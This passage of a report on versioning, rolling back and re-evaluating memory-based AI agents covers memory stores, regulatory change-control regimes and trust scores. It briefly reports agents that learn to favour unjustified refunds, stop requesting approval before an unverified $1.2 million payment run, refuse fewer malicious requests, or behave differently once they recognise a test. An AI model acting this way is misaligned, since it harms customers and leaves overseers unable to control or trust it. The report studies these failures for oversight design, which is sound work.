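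This works only if the versions still exist. Anthropic may delete a version 30 days after it was written, although it always keeps the recent versions of a document that is still in the store. Suppose an agent recorded a customer's allergy in March and deleted the note yesterday. The version containing the text is months old, and the exception no longer applies because the document is gone, so Anthropic may delete that version. The history can therefore have gaps even for last week, when the note was still in the store. A developer who needs a dependable history has to export versions regularly.

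### A fixed agent version with changing memory

Anthropic's *Start a session* explains that developers can tie a session to a specific agent version. If they don't, the session uses the latest one. According to Anthropic's technical reference, *Sessions*, a session can also load a code repository at a particular commit (a saved state of the code). But for a memory store, developers can specify only the ID, type of access and instructions, not a version or date. The session therefore gets the store's current contents, which other sessions sharing the store can change while it runs.

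To run version 3 of an agent with its June 1 memory, a developer would have to rebuild that memory in a new store, attach that store as read-only and make sure nobody else edited it. Archiving the original store would make it permanently read-only, but Anthropic does not allow new sessions to use an archived store.

Developers can change an agent's model, system prompt, tools or skills for a single session without creating a new version. The session's details show the configuration it used, but the version number still refers to the original agent. A reliability record that groups results by version number alone could mix results from two models, so evaluators should save each session's full configuration.

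### Dreams that leave the original intact

Memory stores accumulate duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries as agents work. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a process called "dreaming" to clean them up (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). OpenAI uses the same name for ChatGPT's background process.

A dream uses an existing memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions as input. The developer selects a model, which merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries with the latest values and adds patterns it finds in the transcripts. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the process writes the result to a new store and never changes the original. A dream typically takes a few minutes to a few hours.

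Both stores exist afterward, so a developer can compare them before switching. The developer attaches each store read-only to sessions with the same agent configuration, runs the same probes several times, and checks which results differ. The stores' descriptions should also match, since they go into the system prompt. This test could reveal the kind of rewriting damage that Zhang and colleagues found, which a developer might miss when only reading the new store.

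Dreaming can also help agents. Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a company that uses its agents for legal work, but gives neither the starting rate nor the number of tasks. Developers can let dreaming update memory automatically, without anyone first comparing the old and new versions.

Returning to the original store is also the easiest fix if the new one performs badly. Anthropic suggests archiving or deleting the original after the switch, but deletion destroys its version history, and archiving prevents new sessions from using it. A cautious developer would keep it available until the new store had its own reliability record. The developer would also have to check for anything agents wrote to the original while the dream was running, because the new store starts as a copy and may lack those changes.

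### Finding the right version from a description

Someone who wants to undo a change may not know its date or version number. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts requests in ordinary language, such as a request to restore the agent's memory to how it was before a conversation about a trip to Paris. The system works with Google's Agent Development Kit, an open-source framework for building agents.

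ChronoMem saves a snapshot of the entire memory after every write, along with a short description of what changed. When a user asks to go back, it searches the descriptions twice, once for matching words and once for similar meaning, and ranks the versions in each search. It then combines the rankings:

score = 1 / (60 + w) + 1 / (60 + m)

Here w is a version's position in the word search and m its position in the meaning search. A version that comes first in one search and tenth in the other scores about 0.0307. A version that comes third in both scores 0.0317, so it ranks higher. A separate model then reorders the best candidates and picks one, and the system restores that snapshot.

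Su and colleagues tested the selection on LoCoMo, a collection of very long conversations. The requests contained no dates or version numbers.

| Method | Correct version chosen | Correct version in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Word search | 9.3% | 22.3% |
| Meaning search | 8.7% | 23.6% |
| Both searches combined | 12.0% | 28.1% |
| ChronoMem, with reordering | 20.5% | 38.9% |

ChronoMem was the most accurate method, but it chose the wrong version about four times in five. These errors are serious because restoring a version also removes all later ones from the history. A safer system would show the user what it was about to restore and keep the later versions. Developers can also restore a snapshot by its identifier, which avoids the search.

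The researchers also tested whether agents could answer questions as if later conversations had never happened. The table shows F1 scores for three small models.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore later events | 2.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Same instruction, with the full history | 19.3% | 20.6% | 13.5% |
| Search for relevant old memories | 28.9% | 27.1% | 19.4% |
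| ChronoMem | 36.1% | 38.5% | 31.3% |

These models did better when the system removed later information than when the prompt included an instruction to ignore it. Larger models might follow the instruction more reliably. Scores can exceed the rate of choosing the correct version because a neighboring snapshot often contains the same answer.

### Branches from the same starting point

*AgentGit* (Li, Ping and colleagues, 2025) applies version control to a task in progress. It saves checkpoints that include the conversation, tool calls, environment settings and intermediate reasoning. A developer can return to a checkpoint or start several branches from it, and the earlier results remain available.

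In their experiment, agents searched for research papers and then wrote an introduction, an analysis and a discussion. The researchers compared different prompts for the three writing steps. One search method and two prompts for each writing step give eight possible reports. Producing them all from scratch takes 4 × 8 = 32 steps. With checkpoints, the agents run only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15.

AgentGit finished faster than the three frameworks it was compared with. It used far fewer tokens than two of them, AutoGen and Agno, but about as many as LangGraph, which already had a form of rollback. The reports were similar in quality. The experiment measured efficiency, so it does not show that rollback made the agents more reliable.

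AgentGit's checkpoints cover the state of a workflow, not months of accumulated memory. But evaluators can test memory the same way, by starting two runs from one checkpoint and changing only the stored material.

### Memory and skills in one repository

Letta, a company that makes agents with persistent memory, keeps each agent's memory in a repository managed by Git, the version-control system programmers use for code. According to Letta's *MemFS*, the system commits every memory edit and keeps the agent's own skills in the same repository. A Git commit identifies the contents of a whole repository, so one identifier can cover all the memory files and skills. In Claude Managed Agents, a developer has to assemble the equivalent from the versions of separate documents.

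In a Letta agent, some of these files go into the system prompt on every turn, so an edit to memory can change part of the prompt, which people usually think of as fixed. An evaluator who saved only the developer's instructions would miss this change. Letta's memory has no search index by default, so the evaluator would not usually need to save one.

Letta's *Context Repositories* describes helper agents that work on separate copies of the memory and then merge their changes. The system makes a backup before one of these helpers reorganizes the files. Users who keep an agent only on their own computer have to back up the repository themselves.

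Letta's *Agent File (.af)* defines a format for moving or saving a whole agent, including its system prompts, editable memory, tool configurations and model settings. But the settings only name the model, so someone who opens the file a year later still needs a provider that offers that model.

### Last week's prompt with this week's memory

Rolling back one part of an agent can create a combination that nobody has tested. The tianpan.co blog post *The Rollback That Couldn't* gives the example of an agent that starts inventing refund amounts after a prompt update. The team restores last week's prompt, and the agent gets worse.

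| | Prompt | Tool for finding orders | Memory | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week | Old | `lookup_order` | Last week's | Yes |
| This week | New | `orders.search` | This week's | Yes |
| After the rollback | Old | `orders.search` | This week's | No |

The old prompt tells the agent to use a tool that another team has since renamed. With that prompt, the agent also mistakes customer preferences saved in the new prompt's format for instructions. Each part works with the other parts from the same week, so the team responsible for it may find nothing wrong. Three parts with two versions each make eight combinations, and the company has tested only two of them.

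Restoring all three parts would bring back a tested combination, but it would also discard a week of legitimate customer information, and the old tool may no longer exist. The team could instead test the old prompt with a snapshot of this week's memory before putting it into service. It could also keep the new prompt and fix it, which avoids the mismatch but leaves the faulty version running until the fix is ready.

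A detailed version history allows a more selective repair. In Claude Managed Agents, the history links each memory change made by an agent to a session, and the session's details include the agent configuration. A developer could therefore find the memories that agents wrote under the faulty prompt and remove or correct them. This would still miss any errors that an agent with a different prompt had copied from those memories into new ones.

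### What a complete snapshot has to include

To reproduce the conditions behind an answer as closely as possible, an operator would need to identify:

- the exact model and its settings, the full system prompt, the tool definitions and the program code, including any changes for that session;
- every memory store and learned skill, with its contents and the agent's level of access;
- the retrieval corpus, the rules for splitting documents, the embedding model and the retrieval index;
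- the conversation so far and any unfinished background updates to memory;
- the date and time, since these can affect both answers and memory;
- the information that outside services returned, such as an account balance or a web page.

To continue running the agent from that point, the operator would also need the model and instructions used to write its memory. A saved answer from an outside service can help reproduce an old response, but it cannot show what the service would have returned for a different query.

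#### Emails and payments that a rollback leaves in place

Restoring an earlier version of an agent's memory does not reverse the agent's actions outside that memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, notes that payments and sent messages often cannot be literally undone. ChronoMem also does not reverse effects on outside services.

A rollback can also cause new errors. Suppose an agent pays an invoice on Tuesday and records the payment in its memory. On Wednesday, the operator restores Monday's snapshot because of an unrelated error. The agent no longer has a record of the payment, so it may pay the invoice again. To prevent this, the operator needs to keep a separate log of the agent's external actions that isn't rolled back, and the agent has to check it before acting.

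The survey recommends linking each outside action to the stored records that justified it. If a record later proves wrong, the operator can find the affected payments or messages and send refunds or corrections. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any rollback mechanism.

### The cost of keeping every version

Whole-memory snapshots can take up far more space than the memory itself. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 writes, each adding a one-kilobyte note, and the system saves the full memory every time. The number of saved notes is:

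1 + 2 + … + 10,000 = 10,000 × 10,001 / 2 ≈ 50 million

That is about 50 gigabytes of snapshots for a 10-megabyte memory. ChronoMem saves full snapshots so that it can restore a state quickly. Saving only the changes would take much less space, but rebuilding an old state would take longer. An operator can combine the two by recording every change and taking full snapshots less often, including one whenever evaluators run a test.

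Hashes take even less storage. An operator could give the whole store a single fingerprint by hashing a sorted list of every document's path and hash. Evaluators could then check whether the memory in use matched the memory they had tested. But the contents can't be restored from a fingerprint, so the operator still needs the texts to investigate an old answer.

### Millions of separate stores

A company may have one agent configuration and a separate memory store for each customer. With a million customers, it can keep a version history for every store but cannot run a full set of tests on each one.

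The company can test shared material once, since all customers have the same copy, and test a sample of the individual stores. If it randomly selects 3,000 stores and finds no serious failure in any of them, the rule of three lets it be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of stores would fail the same tests. Nearly 1,000 customers could still have a problem, and the figure doesn't cover failures that the tests cannot detect.

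Testing customers' stores also raises privacy concerns, so the company may need to get permission or use synthetic stores instead. Synthetic stores are easier to share with outside evaluators, but the results apply to real customers only if their stores have similar contents that accumulated in a similar way. Version histories are still useful for customers outside the sample. If one of them reports a harmful answer, they can allow the company to reconstruct their store and test it.

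### Deleting personal data from a history

Privacy law can require a company to delete information that it would need to reproduce an old answer. *Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity* (2026) discusses this conflict for systems that analyze documents. An auditor may need to trace a conclusion back to a table cell or footnote, but a person can request erasure of their data under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The paper argues that erasure has to cover the system's entire state as well as the original file.

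Copies and summaries make it difficult to remove information completely. In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), information sometimes remained in material derived from a source after the source was deleted. Deleting everything the test system had recorded as derived from that source removed the remaining information, but most memory systems lack that system's complete record of where each item came from. For example, a dream could copy a customer's address into a new store, and redacting the original would leave the copy in place.

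*FORGETMENOT* (2026) found similar problems in commercial products. Some information remained retrievable after deletion. The memory pages and general questions available to users revealed on average 20% less than the agents had stored, so users may not know what to delete. The paper recommends that regulators require that deleted information no longer affect future answers and tool calls.

One proposed compromise is to encrypt the history and destroy the key when someone requests deletion. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses this method for audit logs, which Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The system derives each entry's key from a main key that covers a longer period. The operator therefore has to destroy or replace the main key's material as well as delete the entry's key, because otherwise the system could derive that key again. The paper does not claim that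 this always satisfies the GDPR, since the remaining metadata may identify someone.

Redaction in Claude Managed Agents also keeps the record of a change while removing its contents. It blanks the hash too, which is a sensible precaution. If the deleted text was only a phone number, someone with the hash could recover it by hashing possible numbers until one matched.

After any of these deletions, nobody can recreate the exact state that evaluators tested. The old results remain valid for that state, and the operator can repeat the probes on the redacted snapshot to see whether the missing information changes the results. If the operator restores an older snapshot, it must reapply every deletion made since that snapshot, or the rollback will bring back data that people had asked it to erase.

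### Reproducing a state and relying on it

An agent restored from a snapshot has the same stored material but may still answer differently. Li and colleagues set their model to be as consistent as possible and noted that its output could still vary slightly for identical input. If an operator restores the agent's memory from June and gets a safe answer, that doesn't show that the answer it gave in June was safe or that its next answer will be.

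The snapshot may also contain the fault the operator wants to remove. A team that notices a problem on Friday might restore Monday's memory, even though the agent saved the mistaken note the weekend before. The operator cannot tell this from version numbers and dates, so it needs test results for each snapshot it might restore.

An agent restored from a snapshot with good results can fail the same way again. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent was still safe after 50 rounds, shortly before it learned to favor refunds. Restoring its memory from round 50 would remove the habit, but if customers kept rewarding unjustified refunds, the agent could soon learn it again.

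## When should a learned change require a new evaluation?

Saved versions let an operator test any state an agent has been in, but an agent that learns from every task produces more states than anyone can test. The operator therefore needs a rule for which changes require new evidence. A strict rule limits the agent to the permissions supported by evidence about its current state, while a lenient one lets it keep its record as it learns, as an employee does. Lawmakers in the EU and the United States have adopted a compromise for some products that allows a range of changes to be approved in advance.

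### A trading agent that learns a new way to place orders

Shajari illustrates the strict rule with an investment system. Several agents analyze companies and market signals, and a portfolio-management agent turns their recommendations into orders for a broker. This agent practices by paper trading (placing simulated orders) and uses the experience to revise its memory, its record of what it can do, its rules for routing tasks and a learned skill for executing orders. The model, the broker login and the owner stay the same, but the harness (the software and stored material around the model) changes from h17 to h18.

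Evaluators had tested how h17 executes orders. For a piece of evidence e at time t, Shajari writes the requirement that evidence be both valid and applicable as:

Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X(t))

X(t) describes the agent and its circumstances, including its model, its stored material, the services it depends on and the state of the market. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and has not expired. It is applicable if X(t) still meets the conditions under which the evidence can support a claim. The h17 test remains valid after the update, but it does not apply to h18.

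Unless other evidence covers h18, nothing supports the claim that the agent executes orders reliably, even though nobody has found a fault in h18 and it may trade better than h17. The owner's policy specifies what the agent may do when a claim lacks support. In this example, the agent can keep analyzing securities and running simulations, but either a person must approve its live orders or the new skill goes back to paper trading. If an independent evaluation of h18 goes well, the policy can restore live trading. It can also expand the agent's permissions up to a ceiling that the owner sets separately and that does not rise when the agent learns a new ability.

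#### What a test result covers

Whether a learned change requires a new evaluation depends largely on how broadly the evaluators define the scope of a result. If a result covers only the exact contents of h17, it no longer applies once the agent adds a note about a colleague's preferred name. If it covers the model with any memory contents, provided that the order-execution skill stays the same, it still applies after the note is added but not after the new skill is. The evaluators could even extend the scope to every skill the agent learns from paper trading. To justify that, they would have to test many such skills, because a clean result for h17 provides little evidence about skills the agent has yet to write.

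Shajari lets the operator decide how much the agent may do after a learned change, as long as the evidence supports the decision. The operator can restrict the agent to simulations or recommendations until new tests are ready, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep all of them if the old evidence explicitly covers the new state.

The system finds the affected permissions with a dependency map that links each permission to claims, each claim to evidence, and each piece of evidence to the conditions it assumes. The operator then doesn't have to re-test everything, but the system misses any dependency that nobody recorded. For example, few developers would have expected SE-Agent's lessons from fixing bugs to make it refuse fewer malicious requests. If the map had linked those lessons only to coding ability, the system would have kept treating the old safety result as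 valid.

#### Orders approved before the change

An agent may also have actions waiting when its permissions change. Suppose the system approves an order and queues it, and the agent's trading limit falls before the order reaches the broker. A program that checks only whether the order was approved will send it anyway.

To prevent this, Shajari gives each set of permissions a number, the authority epoch, which goes up by one whenever the permissions change. An order approved under epoch 41 carries that number. If the current epoch is 42 when the order reaches the gateway, the gateway rejects it, and the agent has to request approval again. A learned change that doesn't alter the permissions doesn't change the epoch, so adding a harmless note doesn't cancel every waiting order.

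#### What the prototype showed

Shajari tested these rules in an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. Replacing the model reduced the agent's permissions. In another test, the agent stayed the same but the market entered conditions that its evaluation had not covered. The agent had been allowed to place live orders of up to $10,000 on its own, but now it could only propose paper orders of up to $1,000, with human approval. It regained its old permissions when the market returned to normal. Changing the color theme of a dashboard did not affect its permissions.

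Owners with different risk tolerances can grant different permissions on the same evidence. After an identical change, a cautious owner's policy ended live trading and set a $1,000 limit, while a more tolerant owner's policy kept live trading with a $5,000 limit. Evaluators can establish what the evidence supports, but the owner has to decide how much risk to accept.

None of these tests involved an agent that learned, and the update from h17 to h18 is an illustration. The experiments show that the software follows its written rules, not that the rules would catch a dangerous skill. Shajari also acknowledges that valid, applicable evidence can still mislead, because an agent that recognizes a test may behave differently in real work.

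Recalculating permissions took under four microseconds in a related configuration of the prototype. Almost all the burden of the strict rule comes from producing new evidence and restricting the agent in the meantime.

### The case for keeping the record

On one view, an agent's memories are experience, and only a change to what the agent is or what it may do should put its record in doubt. An accountant with ten good years of work does not lose that record by learning a new spreadsheet program, because they were learning throughout those years and the record already reflects how well they learn. The same argument applies to an agent that writes notes as part of its job. The company tested and deployed an agent that takes notes, so another note is expected behavior.

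Constant resets would also make a record impossible to build. Suppose a company estimates an agent's chance of success with a common formula:

trust score = (1 + s) / (2 + n)

The score is (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n tasks. An agent with no history starts at 0.5. After 300 successes in 302 tasks, its score is 301/304, or about 0.99. If the agent wrote a note after each task and every new note reset the count, its score could never rise above 2/3, and a highly reliable agent could have the same score as one that had succeeded once by luck.

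Resetting the reliability record after every update could also make agents worse. Developers who have to pay for a full evaluation each time have a reason to turn learning off, even where it would correct mistakes. The old results also usually carry some information. Most of the answers in Ning and Li's experiment survived a sevenfold increase in the corpus, so discarding the earlier tests would have lost mostly good evidence.

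A developer can apply this view by including a major version number in the agent's name. Memory updates and small prompt edits don't change the number. The developer raises it, and resets the score to 0.5, only when the agent takes on a new role, gains the power to make new kinds of decisions or gets looser limits on its behavior. Each result can also include a fingerprint of the agent's configuration, so that the developer can check for drift between resets.

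The strongest support for the view comes from the EU AI Act, under which a system can keep learning after its assessment and legally remain the same system. But the provider must have determined and assessed the changes beforehand, a condition that the employee comparison leaves out.

### Testing the employee comparison

Employers rely on more than a work record. Shajari points out that supervision, approval rules, professional duties and the fear of losing a job or a reputation all limit what trusted employees do with their freedom. A company can build some of these limits into software, for example by requiring a second approval for large payments, but it cannot assume that an agent will care about its career, or will notice an exceptional case and hold back.

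Learning a skill also tends not to change people's unrelated behavior. An accountant who masters a spreadsheet program does not usually become more willing to help with fraud. The results for SE-Agent show that this kind of willingness can change in an agent when it learns something unrelated. A mistaken lesson can also spread faster among agents than among people, because a company can copy one agent's memory to a thousand others in minutes.

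The hardest problem for the lenient rule is distinguishing changes to memory from changes to authority. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the note that led to the unverified $1.2 million payment run was an ordinary memory update. In practice, the agent had stopped asking for approval, but the version number would have stayed the same because nobody had changed the agent's role or formally given it more power.

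Chen and colleagues describe this difference as one between permission to store something and permission for it to influence an action. A document may become evidence, then an instruction, then a standing rule for using a tool, through steps that each look routine. They also argue that an update's usefulness does not entitle the agent to apply it more widely. A developer who wants to maintain trust in an agent as its memory changes therefore has to check whether a note acts as an instruction, and whether it affects tools that can spend money or disclose information.

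The comparison does support gradual promotion. New employees often start with supervised or reversible work, and Shajari proposes something similar for agents, whose permissions would expand one activity at a time. Good results in paper trading might justify small live orders in easily traded stocks, with borrowing and derivatives still off limits. They would not justify full live trading, because simulations may not reproduce how large orders move prices or how some orders are only partly filled. The agent could not decide for itself whether the results it supplied were good enough.

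Agents are easier to re-evaluate than employees because a company can copy them. It can test a snapshot of the changed agent on 600 practice payments overnight while the previously tested version keeps working, so a new evaluation need not interrupt the agent's job or erase its history.

The argument for experience is therefore a sound objection to resetting everything after every note, but Shajari does not propose that. It is a much weaker argument for trusting a new payment skill with real money on the grounds that the agent was reliable without it.

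### Approving a range of changes in advance

A company can define the permitted changes before the agent starts learning, so it doesn't have to decide each case from scratch. This resembles the view that a reliability record covers changes made under a tested rule. Evaluators examine the rule, the limits on what it may change and the tests each change must pass. Two existing legal regimes work roughly this way, although neither was written for agent memory.

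#### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, changes the purpose for which it was assessed, or both.

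Under the EU AI Act, a substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The official explanation of the rule, on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and specifies that the provider must have assessed the changes at the time of the conformity assessment.

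Schnurr concludes that learning from users' interactions or feedback can fall within the exception, but only while the system stays inside the limits of its risk assessment. If an agent starts to treat some group of applicants worse, the provider's documenting that it "learns from experience" would therefore do little to bring that change within the exception.

In one of Schnurr's cases, a retailer buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to consider existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds an analysis of candidates' videos. Together these changes probably amount to a substantial modification. Retraining the same system each year on recent applications is a harder case, because the data are of the same kind but accuracy may shift between demographic groups. The party that makes a substantial modification becomes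 the system's provider, so a customer who adds new data could take on the seller's legal duties.

A new assessment need not repeat every test. The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding explanation of EU product rules, says that existing tests and documents can remain valid for aspects of a product that a modification does not affect. This is close to Shajari's selective approach and has the same weakness, which is that someone has to know what the change affects.

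Approving systems separately can also miss interactions between them. In another of Schnurr's cases, a hospital system that scores patients' risk before surgery gets an update under its approved plan and becomes more accurate for elderly patients. A second system, which uses those scores to set its alarms on the ward, may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Agents that share a memory or a document collection could affect one another in the same way.

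The high-risk duties will not apply until late 2027 or 2028. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, and Schnurr urged it to publish examples of changes that do and do not qualify. Schnurr wrote the paper for a series by the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank. Members including Apple and Microsoft gave the series support or input.

#### Change control plans for medical devices

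In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical device. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the agency approve some changes beforehand through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

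- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with criteria that each one must meet;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

If the FDA authorizes the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make changes that follow it without a new submission for each. The current edition of the guidance, from August 2025, keeps the same approach. It covers changes that engineers make by hand and changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. Its recommendations do not bind manufacturers, although the statute does.

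The FDA recommends test data that are independent of the data used to build the model. The equivalent for an agent with memory would be to keep test questions and their answers out of its memory, since otherwise it could pass by looking them up.

When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with one that has a change plan, the law requires a comparison with the older device as it was before any changes under the plan. An operator could similarly compare every new state with the last fully evaluated snapshot. If a plan allows each update to lower accuracy by up to half a percentage point, and the operator compares each version only with the one before it, 20 acceptable updates could lower accuracy by 10 points. A fixed baseline would limit the total loss to half a point.

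#### Do these rules cover memory and documents?

Both regimes would need interpretation. The EU exception refers to changes in the algorithm and performance of a system that learns. A saved note doesn't change the model's algorithm but can change the performance of the whole system, and the Act regulates systems as well as models. Schnurr's list of changes that may affect a system's risks includes additional data sources, new tools and revised system prompts. It does not name persistent memory, but a note that enters the prompt in every session has much the same effect as a revised prompt.

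The FDA guidance describes modifications to the AI model, and its definitions of data cover training, tuning and test data. A patient's saved preferences and a searchable collection of treatment guidelines fall into none of these categories. A manufacturer could argue that a new entry in a patient's record is ordinary input, which the device was built to read. That argument would be harder to make for a procedure that the device wrote after treating one patient and then applied to others, because the procedure would change how the device works for everyone.

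A provider can avoid much of this uncertainty by naming the stored material in its plan. The plan might allow new facts about a user but not new instructions, or new versions of existing documents but not new sources. The limits still need to be wide enough to be useful and narrow enough to test. A provider has an incentive to set them widely, since changes within them don't require a new assessment.

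### One week of changes under the three rules

We can compare the rules using an example with invented figures. A company has an assistant that answers employees' questions about travel expenses and pays claims of up to $200. Neither the high-risk rules nor the device rules would normally apply to it, but the company can still use their method. It tested the assistant on 400 questions and 600 practice payments and found no failures. Each test costs $1 to run and score.

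Over the next week, the assistant changes in three ways:

- On Monday it saves the finance manager's preference for brief answers.
- On Wednesday it writes a script that reads receipts and fills in the payment form, and saves it for reuse.
- On Friday someone adds 500 documents from a company that the employer has just bought, including that company's expense rules.

The payment step takes its limits from a fixed table, so the preference and the documents affect only the answers to questions.

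If the company has a plan, it allows style preferences after 50 test questions, scripts that use existing tools after 300 practice payments, and new editions of existing documents after 100 questions. It does not allow documents from a new source.

| Change | Keep the record | Derive permissions again | Follow an approved plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answers | No new tests | 400 questions, $400 | 50 questions, $50 |
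| Payment script | No new tests | 600 payments, $600 | 300 payments, $300 |
| 500 documents | No new tests | 400 old questions and 100 new ones, $500 | Outside the plan: the same 500 questions, $500 |
| **Cost of testing each change separately** | **$0** | **$1,500** | **$850** |

#### Keeping the record

The assistant's role and payment limit haven't changed, so its owner runs no tests and relies on complaints and routine checks. If the new script pays the wrong amount on 1% of claims and the assistant handles 300 a week, the company should expect about three wrong payments a week. Those could cost it up to $600, which is as much as repeating all 600 practice payments would cost. If the payment limit were $10, the weekly loss would be at most $30, and skipping the test would be easier to defend.

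The company might also take a while to notice. There is about a 5% chance that a whole week would pass without an error, and staff would have to recognize the errors that did occur. Brief answers could leave out exceptions to a rule, and an employee who has never read the rule would not notice the omission.

#### Deriving permissions again

Under the strict rule, the company can save money by testing all three changes together on Friday's snapshot. This test requires 500 questions and 600 payments and costs $1,100. The old questions alone would not be enough because none of them covers the newly acquired company. An assistant could pass them all and still give employees there the wrong limit.

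If the company lets the assistant use the script before the tests are finished, a person has to approve each payment. At two minutes a claim, 300 claims would take 10 hours of staff time. It would usually be better to keep the script out of live work and have a copy of the assistant try it in a sandbox. The old test results still apply to payments made by the old method, so the assistant can keep making those in the meantime.

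If a joint test fails, the result doesn't show which change was responsible. The company would then have to repeat the failed cases with one change removed at a time.

#### Following a plan

Under the plan, the assistant can start using the preference and the script after smaller tests, which cost $350 in total. Part of the saving comes from accepting a higher limit on the script's error rate. If the script has no failures in 300 practice payments, the company can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%, compared with 0.5% after 600. An owner who needs the lower limit has to write it into the plan and pay for the larger test.

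The documents come from a new source, so they need the same evaluation the strict rule would require. The assistant can keep searching its old index until that evaluation is finished. For a few days, employees of the acquired company would have to ask a person instead, which is safer than getting an answer based on the wrong company's policy.

The company also has to test the plan before relying on it. It might try 20 sample preferences with 50 questions each and 10 sample scripts with 300 payments each, which would cost $4,000. In a week with one preference, one script and some documents within the plan, the tests still needed would cost $450, compared with $1,000 for repeating all the original tests. The savings would cover the initial $4,000 in about eight such weeks.

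Even so, ten good sample scripts would not justify dropping the test for each new one. If 25% of the assistant's scripts were faulty, a sample of ten would still contain no faulty scripts about 6% of the time. The company has run 3,000 practice payments but has seen only ten scripts, and the next script will be untested.
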